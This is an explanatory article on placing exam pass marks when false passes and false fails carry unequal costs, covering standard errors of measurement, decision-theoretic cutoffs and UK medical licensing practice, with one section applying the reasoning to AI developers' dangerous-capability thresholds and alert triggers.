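# Placing pass marks when one kind of error costs more than the other: licensing exams and AI capability thresholds

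## Pass marks, measurement error and the two kinds of wrong decision

A pass mark, or cut score, is the lowest score that counts as a pass. Licensing exams in medicine, law and engineering have one. Because no test measures perfectly, some people who should fail will pass, and some who should pass will fail. One of these mistakes can do much more harm than the other. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, by Zieky and Perie, gives airline pilots as an easy case, because licensing a pilot who should have failed is clearly worse than turning away one who should have passed.

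Professional licensing bodies have long dealt with this problem. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, cite estimates that more than 1,100 professions in the United States require a license, covering about 30 percent of the workforce. These licenses are mainly meant to protect the public from incompetent practitioners. Since 2023, developers of the most capable AI models have faced a related problem in judging from test results whether a model can do something dangerous. Overlooking a dangerous model may do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

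### Observed scores and true scores

Suppose a candidate scores 63 on an exam. With a different set of equally hard questions, the same candidate might have scored 58 or 66. The 63 is the observed score. The true score is the average the candidate would get over endless equivalent versions of the exam, and measurement error is the difference between the two. In classical test theory, a framework from the early twentieth century that testers still use widely, observed score = true score + error. Over many versions, the errors average out to zero.

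The name "true score" is a little misleading, because it means a candidate's average score over repetitions of the test, not their real competence. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that the score is an average and that somebody has to decide what counts as a repetition, perhaps new questions, a new day or a new grader. They see no universally right choice.

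Some faults in a test therefore do not show up as measurement error. If an arithmetic exam uses needlessly difficult English, weak readers will score too low on every version, so their true score understates their arithmetic ability. Testers call this a problem of validity (whether the test measures what it should), and making the test more precise will not fix it.

Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between candidates. It runs from 0 to 1. Under the classical assumptions, it also equals the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of the test. The rest of the variation, 1 − reliability, is error. Multiplying that share by the variance of the observed scores (the square of their standard deviation, SD) gives the variance of the errors, and taking the square root turns it back into marks:

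SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical distance between an observed score and the true score. It is more useful than reliability for placing a pass mark because it is in marks and changes little from one group of candidates to another, whereas the same exam looks less reliable when the candidates are very similar. The SEM formula averages over everyone who took the test, but error usually varies along the scale, so the relevant figure for a pass/fail decision is the conditional SEM, meaning the SEM at the pass mark.

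### An exam with a standard error of 4 marks

An invented licensing exam has 100 marks, and its board defines competence as a true score of at least 60. Observed scores average 70, with a standard deviation of 10, and the reliability is 0.84. The variance of the observed scores is therefore 100, of which 84 reflects real differences between candidates and 16 is error. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is 10 × √0.16 = 4 marks.

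If the errors follow a normal curve, about two thirds of candidates score within 4 marks of their true score, and about one in twenty scores more than 8 marks away from it. With a pass mark of 60, a competent candidate whose true score is 64 fails 16 percent of the time, and an incompetent one whose true score is 56 passes equally often. A candidate whose true score is exactly 60 has an even chance of passing.

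These figures are only as accurate as the reliability estimate of 0.84. Testing the same people twice is expensive, so most programs estimate reliability from one sitting, by checking how consistently people score across different parts of the exam. As Lee and Harris point out, a single sitting can't show how much a person's score varies from day to day, so the estimate will probably be too high if the board cares about that variation. If the reliability across different days were 0.75, the SEM would be 5 marks.

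### Four outcomes

Crossing the candidate's true state with the board's decision gives four possible outcomes. For 1,000 candidates on this exam, with the pass mark at 60 and with true scores and errors both normally distributed, the expected numbers are:

| | Qualified (true score 60 or more) | Unqualified (true score below 60) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** (observed score 60 or more) | 813 correct passes | 28 false passes |
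| **Fail** (observed score below 60) | 49 false fails | 110 correct fails |

False fails outnumber false passes here because the average candidate scores 70, which puts more people just above the pass mark than just below it. The board sees only the 841 passes and 159 fails, not this table, and as Margolis and colleagues note, it cannot tell which individuals it has misclassified. It cannot find out later from the people who failed either, since they never get the license and nobody can observe how they would have practiced.

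What happens if the board moves the mark while leaving the definition of competence at 60?

| Pass mark | False passes per 1,000 | False fails per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 46 | 24 |
| 60 | 28 | 49 |
| 62 | 15 | 89 |

Raising the mark from 60 to 62 changes the result only for the 53 candidates who scored in between. On this exam, 40 of them are qualified and 13 are not, so the board fails about three more qualified people for each additional unqualified one. That trade-off might be well worth making when licensing pilots, but a very bad one when licensing florists. Any change to the mark involves a similar trade-off, because the candidates near it are always a mix of qualified and unqualified people whom the board cannot tell apart by score.

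A more precise test can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the board made the exam four times as long, with questions of the same quality, and still reported the result out of 100. The SEM would fall from 4 marks to 2. With the pass mark back at 60, false passes would drop from 28 to 16 and false fails from 49 to 22. The longer exam would require more testing time and question writing, and no exam would be long enough to eliminate either error.

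### The required level, the precision and the costs

People who argue over pass marks tend to confuse three questions. One is how much a practitioner needs to know, which is a judgment. Kane and Kane (2018), writing for bar examiners, say that people set standards rather than discover them. Their example is the US National Institutes of Health's adoption of new body mass index cutoffs in 1998, which reclassified almost 30 million Americans as overweight. Clinical research supported the cutoffs, so they were not capricious, but such research usually supports a range, and someone has to choose a cutoff within it.

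Exam boards typically ask a panel of experts to choose the pass mark. In one common method, each expert imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the chance that the candidate would answer each question correctly. Averaging the estimates for each question and adding up the averages gives a suggested pass mark. Another panel would probably have arrived at a different number, and Zieky and Perie say there is no "true" pass mark for even a perfect panel to discover.

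The exam's precision is a matter of fact, at least once the board has decided what counts as a repetition of the exam. The board can estimate the standard error of measurement (SEM) from data, and the estimate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about the proper standard for lawyers.

How much harm each mistake does is a separate question. For the bar exam, Kane and Kane say that passing unqualified candidates can lead to ineffective representation and malpractice. Failing able graduates can leave them unable to work or repay their loans, and leave clients with higher fees or overloaded lawyers. People can agree on these facts and still weigh them differently. Zieky and Perie call the choice in school testing a matter of values, on which reasonable people will disagree. They add that if passing undeserving students did no harm, the best policy would be to pass everyone and have no pass mark.

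It is useful to separate the required level, the measurement error and the damage done by wrong decisions because each calls for a different remedy. If someone wants a tougher exam because they think new practitioners know too little, the definition of competence should go up. If they think the results are too noisy, the exam needs more or better questions. If they think false passes do much more damage than false fails, the pass mark should be above 60 even though competence still means 60. Setting the pass mark on the observed score therefore requires weighing the damage from each kind of error, as well as knowing the required level and the SEM, and there are ways to calculate a mark that takes this damage into account.

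Standard practice already makes some room for this. The panel's pass mark is provisional, and policymakers set the final one. They may adjust the panel's number because they think it is better to pass a marginal candidate than to fail one.

### Capability thresholds for AI models

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets one for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Nobody can test that directly, so developers give the model a set of tasks and, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes, compare the results with the threshold to decide whether the model has crossed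 it. This closely resembles an exam. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes assessments in which experts identify the relevant capabilities and testers calibrate the difficulty of the tasks. The tasks are a small sample of those the testers could have chosen, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. So there is an observed score, a true score, an error between them and a line where the decision changes.

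Models near a threshold are common. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that some of its models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it was substantially unsure whether they had passed them. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so the results of these tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, though they don't make a strong case that it is high either. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

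Only part of that uncertainty is measurement error of the kind an SEM describes. A model could get the same high marks on every version of a biology quiz, with hardly any random error, and testers might still not know whether it could help an amateur build a weapon. That is a validity problem, like the arithmetic exam in difficult English. Another validity problem, which licensing boards mostly avoid, is that a model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance. Licensing candidates can be relied on to try because they want to pass.

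### Opposite directions, opposite words

A high score is reassuring on a licensing exam but alarming on a test of dangerous capabilities. Boards that want to protect the public therefore raise the pass mark, while AI developers with the same aim lower the trigger, the test result that starts a response. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes such triggers, called "alert thresholds". They are meant to show that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment, and Google calls the margin a "safety buffer".

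Suppose that a test of some dangerous skill has the same numbers as the invented exam, with an SEM of 4 and a capability threshold at a true score of 60. If the trigger is also set at 60, the test will miss a model exactly at the threshold half the time. Lowering the trigger to 55 reduces that to about one time in ten, but more models whose true scores are below the threshold will set it off.

The term "false positive" also has opposite meanings in the two fields. In the exam literature a positive result is a pass, so Margolis and colleagues use "false positive" for an unqualified candidate who passes. AI testing follows medicine, where a positive result indicates disease, so a false positive is a model that looks dangerous but is not. Plainer names avoid confusing the error that licensing boards usually fear most with the one that AI developers would usually rather make.

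| What happens | Plain name | Technical name in its own field | What makes it rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unqualified candidate passes | False pass | False positive | Raising the pass mark |
| A qualified candidate fails | False fail | False negative | Lowering the pass mark |
| Testers judge a model above the threshold to be below it | Missed dangerous model | False negative | Lowering the trigger |
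| Testers treat a model below the threshold as above it | False alarm | False positive | Raising the trigger |

An AI developer who followed a licensing manual's advice to keep false positives rare, but read "false positives" in the medical sense, would raise the capability threshold and miss more dangerous models.

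## Calculating a pass mark from the costs of each error

A licensing board that regards a false pass as worse than a false fail still has to decide how far to raise the pass mark. In the 1970s psychometricians, who study the design and statistics of tests, worked out a way to calculate this, mostly for mastery tests, which check whether a student has learned one unit of a course well enough to start the next. Hambleton and Novick suggested in 1973 using decision theory, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing under uncertainty. Huynh and a group of Dutch researchers developed the idea, and van der Linden (1980), in *Decision models for use with criterion-referenced tests*, derived pass marks for several ways of measuring the harm from a wrong decision. Rudner recounts in *Measurement Decision Theory* that others used the same theory to decide when to stop testing a candidate.

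The calculation starts from the expert panel's number. Van der Linden pointed out in *Some Thoughts on the Use of Decision Theory to Set Cutoff Scores* (1984) that the experts' question-by-question estimates (the Angoff method) add up to a required true score, not a pass mark. A board that uses this number directly as the pass mark treats the exam as if it had no measurement error.

### The cost rule

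The simplest assumption is that every false pass does the same amount of harm, C(false pass), and every false fail does the same amount, C(false fail), however far the candidate is from the required level. Correct decisions do no harm. Psychometricians call this threshold loss, because the harm jumps from zero to its full amount as the true score crosses the required level.

Take a candidate with some particular score, and let p be the chance that a person with that score is competent. If the board passes this candidate, the chance of a false pass is 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × C(false pass). If the board fails them, the expected harm is p × C(false fail). It should pass the candidate if passing does no more expected harm than failing:

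(1 − p) × C(false pass) ≤ p × C(false fail)

Rearranging this gives the rule:

pass when p ≥ C(false pass) / (C(false pass) + C(false fail))

How likely a candidate must be to be competent in order to pass depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the costs are equal, the board should pass anyone who is more likely than not to be competent. If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false fail, it should pass only people who are at least 90 percent likely to be competent. Because the probability of competence rises with the score, the decision switches from fail to pass at a single score, which is the pass mark.

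Assuming that correct decisions cost nothing still lets a board account for their benefits. If licensing a good doctor has benefits, the board can count the loss of those benefits as part of the cost of a false fail. Medical researchers use the same reasoning to set diagnostic cutoffs. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) gives an example for a disease that one person in ten has, in which tripling the cost of a missed case lowers the best cutoff from 526 antibody units to 306.

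### The rule applied to the 100-mark exam

On the invented exam, the required true score is 60, the average score is 70, the reliability is 0.84 and the SEM is 4 marks. What is the chance that someone who scores exactly 60 is competent?

A person who scores 60 has a 67 percent chance of having a true score of 60 or above. The chance is higher than 50 percent because most candidates on this exam are competent, so a person who scores 60 is more likely to be a good candidate having a bad day than a weak one having a good day. Kelley's formula, a standard result in classical test theory, gives the expected true score as a weighted average of the person's own score and the group's average, with the reliability as the weight on the person's own score. Here it is 0.84 × 60 + 0.16 × 70 = 61.6. The true scores of people who scored 60 have a standard deviation of SEM × √reliability, or about 3.7 marks,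 around that figure, and 67 percent of them are at 60 or above.

The chance of competence falls to 50 percent at a score of 58.1. If the two errors are equally costly, the pass mark should therefore be about 2 marks *below* the required level. At a cost ratio of 5.3, the board needs to be 84 percent sure, and the mark is 62.5. (The ratio of 5.3 is convenient for examples because 84 percent of a normal curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its average.)

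With normal true scores and errors, the general formula is:

pass mark = d − (μ − d) × (1 − r)/r + z × SEM/√r

Here d is the required true score, μ is the group's average, r is the reliability, and z is the required chance of competence expressed in standard deviations on a normal curve, so z is 0 for 50 percent and 1 for 84 percent. For this exam the formula comes to 60 − 1.9 + 4.36z, where 1.9 is the adjustment for the group and 4.36z is the adjustment for costs.

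| Cost ratio (false pass ÷ false fail) | Required chance of competence | Pass mark | False passes per 1,000 | False fails per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 56.2 | 64 | 11 |
| 1 | 50% | 58.1 | 45 | 24 |
| 2 | 67% | 60.0 | 28 | 49 |
| 5.3 | 84% | 62.5 | 12 | 100 |
| 10 | 91% | 63.9 | 7 | 141 |
| 20 | 95% | 65.4 | 3 | 188 |

On this exam, a board that leaves the pass mark at 60 is acting as though a false pass were twice as bad as a false fail, even if it thinks it is being neutral between the two errors.

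As the mark rises, preventing each additional false pass also adds more false fails. Raising the cost ratio from 10 to 20 prevents only 3 or 4 false passes per 1,000 candidates and adds 47 false fails. At a ratio of 100, which might be too low for a dangerous AI model but would be very high for most professions, the mark would be 68.3 and 43 percent of candidates would fail. The calculation is also less trustworthy at that ratio, because it depends on the far tail of the normal curve, where a board has little data to check it.

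### A different group of candidates

Suppose a weaker group, with an average of 50 instead of 70 and the same spread, takes the same exam. The required level and the costs stay the same. Someone who scores 60 is now only 33 percent likely to be competent. The equal-cost mark rises from 58.1 to 61.9, and the mark for a cost ratio of 5.3 rises from 62.5 to 66.3.

So the better the group, the lower its pass mark. Van der Linden called this the "regression from the mean effect". It is the reverse of grading on a curve, where a weak class pulls the mark down. The effect shrinks as the exam gets more precise, because the board has less reason to rely on what it knows about the group. With the SEM cut to 2 marks, the original group's equal-cost mark would be 59.5 and its mark for a ratio of 5.3 would be 61.6.

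*Dichotomous decisions based on dichotomously scored items* (Mellenbergh, Koppelaar and van der Linden, 1977) analyzes a 19-question multiple-choice test taken by 184 students in a statistics course for psychology students at the State University at Utrecht. The teachers defined mastery as being able to answer 80 percent of all the questions they might have asked, and they passed anyone with 15 or more right. The paper estimates that 15.6 percent of the students were false passes and 7.0 percent were false fails, so the test misclassified more than a fifth of them.

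If a false pass and a false fail were equally bad, the calculated best mark was 15, which the teachers were already using. It rose to 16 if a false pass was twice as bad and 17 if it was three times as bad, and it fell to 14 if a false fail was two or three times as bad. Raising the mark by two questions, from 15 to 17, would have cut false passes from 15.6 to 4.0 percent and raised false fails from 7.0 to 26.7 percent.

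The equal-cost marks on five other tests in the course were all higher than the teachers' marks. Mellenbergh and colleagues took this to mean that the teachers implicitly considered false fails the worse error. The evidence for that is thin, because a mark reflects its setters' view of the costs only if they chose it with costs in mind. On every one of these tests, the teachers' mark was 80 percent of the number of questions, rounded to a whole number. The teachers may well have given no thought to the costs and made the mistake van der Linden later described, using the required level as the pass mark.

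### Harm that depends on the size of the mistake

The main criticism of threshold loss is that it counts licensing someone with a true score of 59.9 as just as bad as licensing someone with a true score of 40. The criticism is reasonable, because a surgeon who is barely below standard presumably harms fewer patients than one who knows almost nothing.

Van der Linden and Mellenbergh's *Optimal cutting scores using a linear loss function* (1977) uses straight lines instead of a jump. As a candidate's true score rises, the value of passing them rises steadily and the value of failing them falls. The arithmetic is easy because the expected value of each decision depends only on the candidate's expected true score. The board should pass anyone whose expected true score is above the point where the two lines cross. If they cross at 60, the pass mark from Kelley's formula is 58.1.

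The pass mark stays at 58.1 however steep either line is. A board that thinks each missing mark of competence in a licensed practitioner does great harm would draw a steep line for passing. But a steep line also gives a lot of extra credit for passing very able candidates, and the two effects cancel. To raise the pass mark, the board has to move the point where the lines cross, perhaps by subtracting a fixed amount from the value of every license it issues. Moving the crossing point to 62 would raise the pass mark to 60.5.

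Another version counts harm only when the decision is wrong, in proportion to the person's distance from the required level. If each mark of shortfall in someone who passes does 5.3 times as much harm as each mark of surplus in someone who fails, the pass mark is 61.0, compared with 62.5 under threshold loss. It is lower because incompetent people who score near the pass mark tend to be only slightly below the required level. Among people who score 62.5, the incompetent ones fall short by about 2 marks on average, while the competent ones exceed the required level by nearly 5.

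*Assessing and Studying Utility Functions in Psychometric Decision Theory* (Vrijhof, Mellenbergh and van den Brink, 1983) discusses a third shape, the normal ogive, which Novick and Lindley had proposed in 1978. This is an S-shaped curve on which harm rises gradually around the required level and then levels off. It fits the idea that 59 and 61 are not very different, and that the harm a bad practitioner can do is limited. If the curve has a standard deviation of 3 marks and the cost ratio is again 5.3, the pass mark is 63.7. This is higher than under threshold loss because the board now counts passing someone exactly at 60 as half a false pass and failing them as half a false fail, and half a false pass is much worse.

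"False passes are 5.3 times as bad" could therefore mean a pass mark of 61.0, 62.5 or 63.7, whereas doubling the ratio under threshold loss moves the mark by only 1.6. For a board, deciding what a single false pass consists of is probably more important than deciding whether the ratio is 5 or 10.

### Plotting the harm for every possible mark

Calculating a single best pass mark doesn't show how much worse the neighboring marks are. In *The Cut-Score Operating Function*, Grabovsky and Wainer (2017) proposed plotting the error rate against every possible pass mark, with a separate curve for each way of counting the errors. The steeper the curve near a mark, the more the exact choice matters.

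The table below shows the same calculation for the invented exam. The harm figures are for 1,000 candidates under threshold loss, with one false fail counting as one unit of harm.

| Pass mark | Total harm if costs are equal | Total harm at a ratio of 5.3 | Total harm at a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 76 | 362 | 675 |
| 58 | 70 | 268 | 485 |
| 60 | 77 | 198 | 329 |
| 62 | 103 | 166 | 235 |
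| 64 | 149 | 177 | 207 |
| 66 | 212 | 222 | 232 |

At a ratio of 5.3, a mark of 62.5 does the least harm, 165. Any mark between 61 and 64 comes within about 7 percent of that, so a committee doesn't need to agree on an exact mark. Setting the mark much too low is a more serious mistake. If the ratio is really 10, a mark of 58 does more than twice as much harm as a mark of 66.

In *Cut-Score Operating Function Extensions*, Grabovsky, Pace and Runyon (2021) added penalties for the different errors and allowed for uncertainty in the required level. They examined how that uncertainty and the spread of candidates' abilities together affect the best pass mark, and made an online tool so that other testers could do the same for their own exams.

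The second addition is useful because panels disagree, and nobody believes that competence begins at exactly 60. Suppose the board's uncertainty about the required level has a standard deviation of 2 marks. With equal costs, this does not change the best pass mark, because the board's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. With a cost ratio of 5.3, the best pass mark rises from 62.5 to 63.1. Uncertainty about the required level acts like extra measurement error, so the board needs a higher pass mark to compensate. In this model, it has the same mathematical effect as replacing threshold loss with a normal ogive.

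### Getting the costs from people

All of these calculations need a cost ratio, which a board can supply even if it thinks nobody can measure the harm from a bad lawyer in dollars or any other unit. One way is to ask board members how sure they would have to be that a candidate was competent before they would issue a license. If they answer 84 percent, the ratio is 0.84/0.16, or about 5.3. Another way is to ask how many competent people they would turn away to keep out one incompetent person.

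People may give different answers to those two questions. Van der Linden proposed using computer programs to show judges the consequences of their answers and have them reconsider any that conflict. By 1984, one such program, CADA, could help people specify how much they valued different outcomes.

Vrijhof and colleagues tested how well people do at this kind of task. They asked 30 second-year psychology students at the University of Amsterdam to imagine a 12-question exam with a pass mark of 6, worth four weeks of study credit. The session took about two hours and used three methods:

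- In the first, students compared pairs of situations. Each situation combined a true level of knowledge with the resulting chance of passing, and students rated which they preferred and how strongly.
- In the second, they imagined that they had passed, and divided 100 points between two levels of knowledge according to how much each was worth to them. They then did it all again imagining that they had failed.
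- In the third, they picked the curve that best matched their preferences from a book of about 1,800 graphs.

The researchers judged the methods reliable overall, although the model they used to turn answers into a scale described a few students poorly. The answers did not look like threshold loss. When students chose graphs, only one of the 30 picked a threshold curve for passing, and nobody picked one for failing. Straight lines fitted some students reasonably well and many others badly. For a given student, the second and third methods usually gave curves that sloped in the same direction but often bent differently, and the curve's shape can move the pass mark by a mark or more.

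A bigger problem was that the second and third methods measured preferences among passes and preferences among fails on two separate scales. Neither method shows how bad a false pass is compared with a false fail, which is the one number the simple rule requires. The first method can be used to calculate this number, but only if people do the exercise for at least two pass marks, and these students did it for one.

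They were also judging what an exam result was worth to themselves, whereas a licensing board has to judge harm to patients or clients. I would not conclude much from this study about whether boards can state a cost ratio, but it does show that most people can do the tasks and that threshold loss is a poor description of what they care about.

### The dispute over marks that depend on the group

In 1984 de Gruijter and Hambleton listed five problems with the method. The best pass mark changes from one sitting to the next, candidates do not know in advance what mark they need, and the board has to decide which candidates make up the group. The board also has to choose a statistical model of the exam and estimate the numbers that go into it. Van der Linden replied in the same issue that some of these problems affect every way of setting a pass mark, and that others disappear if the board picks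 a suitable version of the method.

Van der Linden defended the changing pass marks partly on the basis of incentives. Students who hear that an exam is easy tend to study less for it. The next group is then weaker, so the best pass mark goes up and students have to start working again. He thought this feedback could keep effort at an acceptable level, but he cited teachers' common experience rather than data. Awkwardly, a student who worked hard would also face a higher pass mark because classmates did not.

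Mellenbergh and colleagues had already said that a student above the required level should have a fair chance of passing whatever the other students know, and conceded that the method's failure to ensure this was a serious drawback for the individual. On one test in the Utrecht course, for example, only about 2 percent of the 163 students had mastered the material, and the equal-cost mark was 20 out of 20. A student who could answer 85 percent of all possible questions would have had an 83 percent chance of reaching the teachers' mark of 16, but only a 4 percent chance of scoring 20.

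The university also had a reasonable case. With the mark at 16, about four in five of the students who passed had not mastered the material, so passing was weak evidence of mastery.

The fairness problem is worse when the calculation is done separately for subgroups. Suppose graduates of one law school average 76 on the invented exam and graduates of another average 64, with the same spread. With equal costs, the best marks would be 57.0 for the first school and 59.2 for the second, so a candidate who scored 58 would pass if they had studied at the first and fail if they had studied at the second. Van der Linden answered that decision theory doesn't require a board to divide candidates this way. He also argued, following earlier work on selection tests, that fairness is a question of values, which a board can include in its costs.

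That deals with subgroups, since a board can refuse to use them. It doesn't help the able student in a weak class, because the whole class is the group. A more precise exam does help, since the group then has less influence on the mark. Basing the calculation on several years of candidates would also help, because one unusual year could not move the mark far.

Telling candidates the mark in advance is easier. Van der Linden suggested publishing the required level and a range in which the pass mark will fall, or fixing the mark beforehand using estimates from similar exams.

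### Marks that need no estimate of the group

A board can estimate the distribution of true scores from the observed scores and the test's reliability, rather than simply guess it, and can check the model against the results. On the 19-question test, the predicted and actual shares of students at each score differed by about 1 percentage point on average. But the same model failed on two of the seven other tests from the course, and Mellenbergh and colleagues could not explain why.

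A board that distrusts the model has other options. Wilcox (1979), in *On False-Positive and False-Negative Decisions with a Mastery Test*, derived upper and lower limits on the two error rates without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of true scores. Huynh's minimax method (1980) doesn't use the distribution at all, and instead chooses the mark that minimizes the expected harm for the worst-case candidate.

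Under threshold loss, the worst case is a candidate right at the required level, because the exam is most likely to misjudge people there. On the invented exam, the minimax mark works out as:

pass mark = d + z × SEM

If the two errors cost the same, the pass mark is the required level, 60. If wrongly passing a candidate costs 5.3 times as much as wrongly failing one, the pass mark is 64. That is one standard error of measurement (SEM) above the required level, an adjustment many boards make out of habit. Candidates can know the pass mark before they sit the exam, and it doesn't depend on who else takes it.

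A board that uses the minimax mark plans as though everyone were a borderline case. Mellenbergh and colleagues made the same objection to a related method, which limits the chance of error for students near the required level and ignores everyone else. For the original group of candidates, the extra harm is fairly small. It is about 7 percent more than with the best mark at a ratio of 5.3, and about 11 percent more when the two errors are equally harmful. But for the weak group, with an average of 50, a mark of 64 is more than 2 marks too low, and the board would pass more incompetent people than its own weighting of the errors justifies.

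Van der Linden also recommended sensitivity analysis, in which the board varies each input and sees how far the pass mark moves. On the invented exam, misjudging the group's average by 2 marks moves the pass mark by only 0.4. Lowering the reliability from 0.84 to 0.75 moves the equal-cost mark from 58.1 to 56.7, but leaves the mark for a cost ratio of 5.3 almost unchanged at 62.4, because the adjustments for the group and for costs happen to cancel. The cost ratio matters more than either input, but a mistake in it still does limited harm. If the true ratio is 10 and the board uses 5.3, it will set the mark at 62.5 instead of 63.9 and do about 8 percent more harm than necessary.

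## Raising or lowering a licensing pass mark by standard errors

Many boards move the panel's pass mark by one or two standard errors of measurement (SEMs) instead of calculating a cost ratio. They raise it if they worry more about false passes and lower it if they worry more about false fails. On the invented 100-mark exam, where the required true score is 60 and the SEM is 4, adding one SEM puts the pass mark at 64. False passes fall from 28 per 1,000 candidates to about 6, and false fails rise from 49 to 143. Subtracting one SEM puts the pass mark at 56, with about 67 false passes and 10 false fails.

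The method is popular because the board doesn't have to know how able the candidates are or put a number on the harm a bad doctor does. But the board still has to choose how many SEMs to add, and that choice implies a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error.

### The steps

1. Take the expert panel's mark as the estimate of the required true score.
2. Estimate the SEM, ideally at the pass mark itself.
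3. Decide which error is worse, and so which way to move the mark, and then by how many SEMs.
4. Write down the reason, preferably before anyone has seen the results.

The second step is harder for a practical exam than for a written one, because the marks depend on which examiner and task a candidate gets. Analysts who studied the UK's clinical test for overseas doctors told the regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), that generalizability analysis would give it a better estimate of the SEM. The analysis splits the variation in scores into the parts due to candidates, tasks, examiners and other factors.

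On the third and fourth steps, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting* (2015) asks the colleges that examine UK specialists to weigh the consequences of each error and set an explicit policy based on them. Settling the policy early also makes the margin easier to defend, because a board that picks its margin after seeing the pass rate will find it hard to show that the pass rate didn't influence it. In a letter about exam errors, the GMC (2025) complained that it often gets requests to approve a change to the pass/fail method after something has gone wrong.

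In a 2010 article on adopting cut scores, Geisinger and McCormick treat the panel's recommendation as one of several pieces of information that decision-makers should consider. So a board may depart from it for reasons other than measurement error, but those reasons should not affect the size of the margin. If the panel was too lenient, the board should change the required level itself.

### One standard error on UK medical exams

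Most doctors who qualified abroad and want to practise in the UK take a two-part test called PLAB. Part 1 is a written paper. Part 2 is an OSCE (objective structured clinical examination), in which candidates move through a series of stations and an examiner marks how they handle a simulated clinical situation at each one.

PLAB 2 sets the cut score for each station by borderline regression, rather than by having a panel estimate the difficulty of each task in advance. The examiner at each station gives every candidate a set of marks and an overall grade, such as "borderline" or "satisfactory". A straight line fitted to the marks and grades shows what mark goes with a borderline performance, and this mark is the station's cut score. The GMC adds up the station cut scores and then adds one standard error of measurement (SEM). The GMC's *Understanding your results* has to explain this addition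 because candidates who add up the scores needed at each station find that the total doesn't match the pass mark.

A working group that reviewed PLAB for the GMC between 2011 and 2014 defended adding one SEM to the pass mark as imperative for patient safety, since passing gives a doctor access to patients. The group wrote that without this margin, some candidates who should fail would undoubtedly pass. It accepted that borderline candidates might find the margin unfair, but called one SEM a reasonable compromise.

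This is a good reason to have a margin, but not a reason to set it at one SEM, because removing a margin of half an SEM or two SEMs would also let through more people who should fail. The group also didn't explain why the GMC added nothing to the Part 1 mark. A likely reason is that someone who wrongly passes Part 1 still has to pass Part 2 before they can treat patients.

The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) similarly adds nothing to the mark for its first written exam and one SEM to the marks for the two later ones. In a worked example from RCEM's *Setting the Pass Mark* (2026), the panel's estimates for a 180-question paper come to 107.12 marks and the SEM is 5.72, so the pass mark is 113. Only 24 percent of candidates in the example passed. For its OSCEs, RCEM sums the cut scores of 16 stations and adds one SEM.

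One SEM is usually a few percent of the available marks. Across 349 sittings of PLAB 2 between 2016 and 2019, the SEM averaged 3.6 percent and ranged from 3.0 to 4.5 percent (Homer, 2020, *Re-conceptualising and accounting for examiner (cut-score) stringency*). The SEM tends to be larger for clinical exams than for written ones. In figures for 2025 and 2026, the UK's Faculty of Sport and Exercise Medicine lists SEMs of about 3 percent for its multiple-choice papers and 4.8 percent for a 12-station OSCE (*Examination Assessment Metrics*).

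Lowering the pass mark can be just as reasonable as raising it. A state that is short of teachers, for example, might well prefer to pass marginal candidates.

### The cost ratio behind each margin

To find the cost ratio that a margin implies, we first assume a flat prior, meaning that the board treats all true scores in the region as equally likely before it sees a candidate's score. The true score of a candidate who scores 64 is then equally likely to be above or below 64, with a standard deviation of one SEM.

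Someone who scores one SEM above the required level therefore has an 84.1 percent chance of being competent. By the cost rule, a board that puts its pass mark there is treating a false pass as 0.841/0.159 = 5.3 times as bad as a false fail. For a margin of k SEMs:

implied cost ratio = Φ(k) / (1 − Φ(k))

Φ(k) is the share of a normal curve that lies below the point k standard deviations above its average. The minimax method gives the same ratios because it also doesn't depend on how able the group is.

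Real groups of candidates are not spread evenly across the scale, so the last two columns of the table apply the same reasoning to the original candidates in the invented exam (who average 70) and to the weaker group (who average 50). These columns use the optimal-mark formula in reverse.

| Margin | Cost ratio with a flat prior | Cost ratio if the group averages 70 | Cost ratio if the group averages 50 |
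|---|---|---|---|
| −1 SEM | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| None | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| +1 SEM | 5.3 | 10 | 2.2 |
| +1.645 SEM | 19 | 38 | 6 |
| +2 SEM | 43 | 85 | 11 |

With a flat prior, increasing the margin from one SEM to two makes a false pass count eight times as much relative to a false fail. A board that wants to be 95 percent sure would use a margin of 1.645 SEMs, which implies that turning away 19 competent people is no worse than licensing one incompetent person. Some boards would accept that ratio for surgeons, but I doubt many would accept it for hairdressers, whom many US states also license.

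With a flat prior, lowering the pass mark by one SEM implies that a false fail is 5.3 times as bad as a false pass. For the stronger group, the same change implies that it is only about twice as bad, because a candidate from that group who scores 56 has a 32 percent chance of being competent.

### Error in the panel's number

The SEM describes the error in candidates' scores. The panel's suggested pass mark also has error, because other experts would have suggested a different one. Testers call the typical size of this error the standard error of judgment, and estimate it by dividing the standard deviation of the panelists' suggested pass marks by the square root of the number of panelists. If 12 panelists suggest pass marks with a standard deviation of 6, the standard error of judgment is 6/√12, or about 1.7 marks.

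The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges wants its members to report the standard error of measurement (SEM) and the standard error of judgment separately. More questions reduce the SEM, while more panelists reduce the standard error of judgment. An error in a candidate's score affects one person, and these errors partly cancel out over a whole sitting. But if the panel sets the pass mark 2 marks too low, everyone at that sitting benefits.

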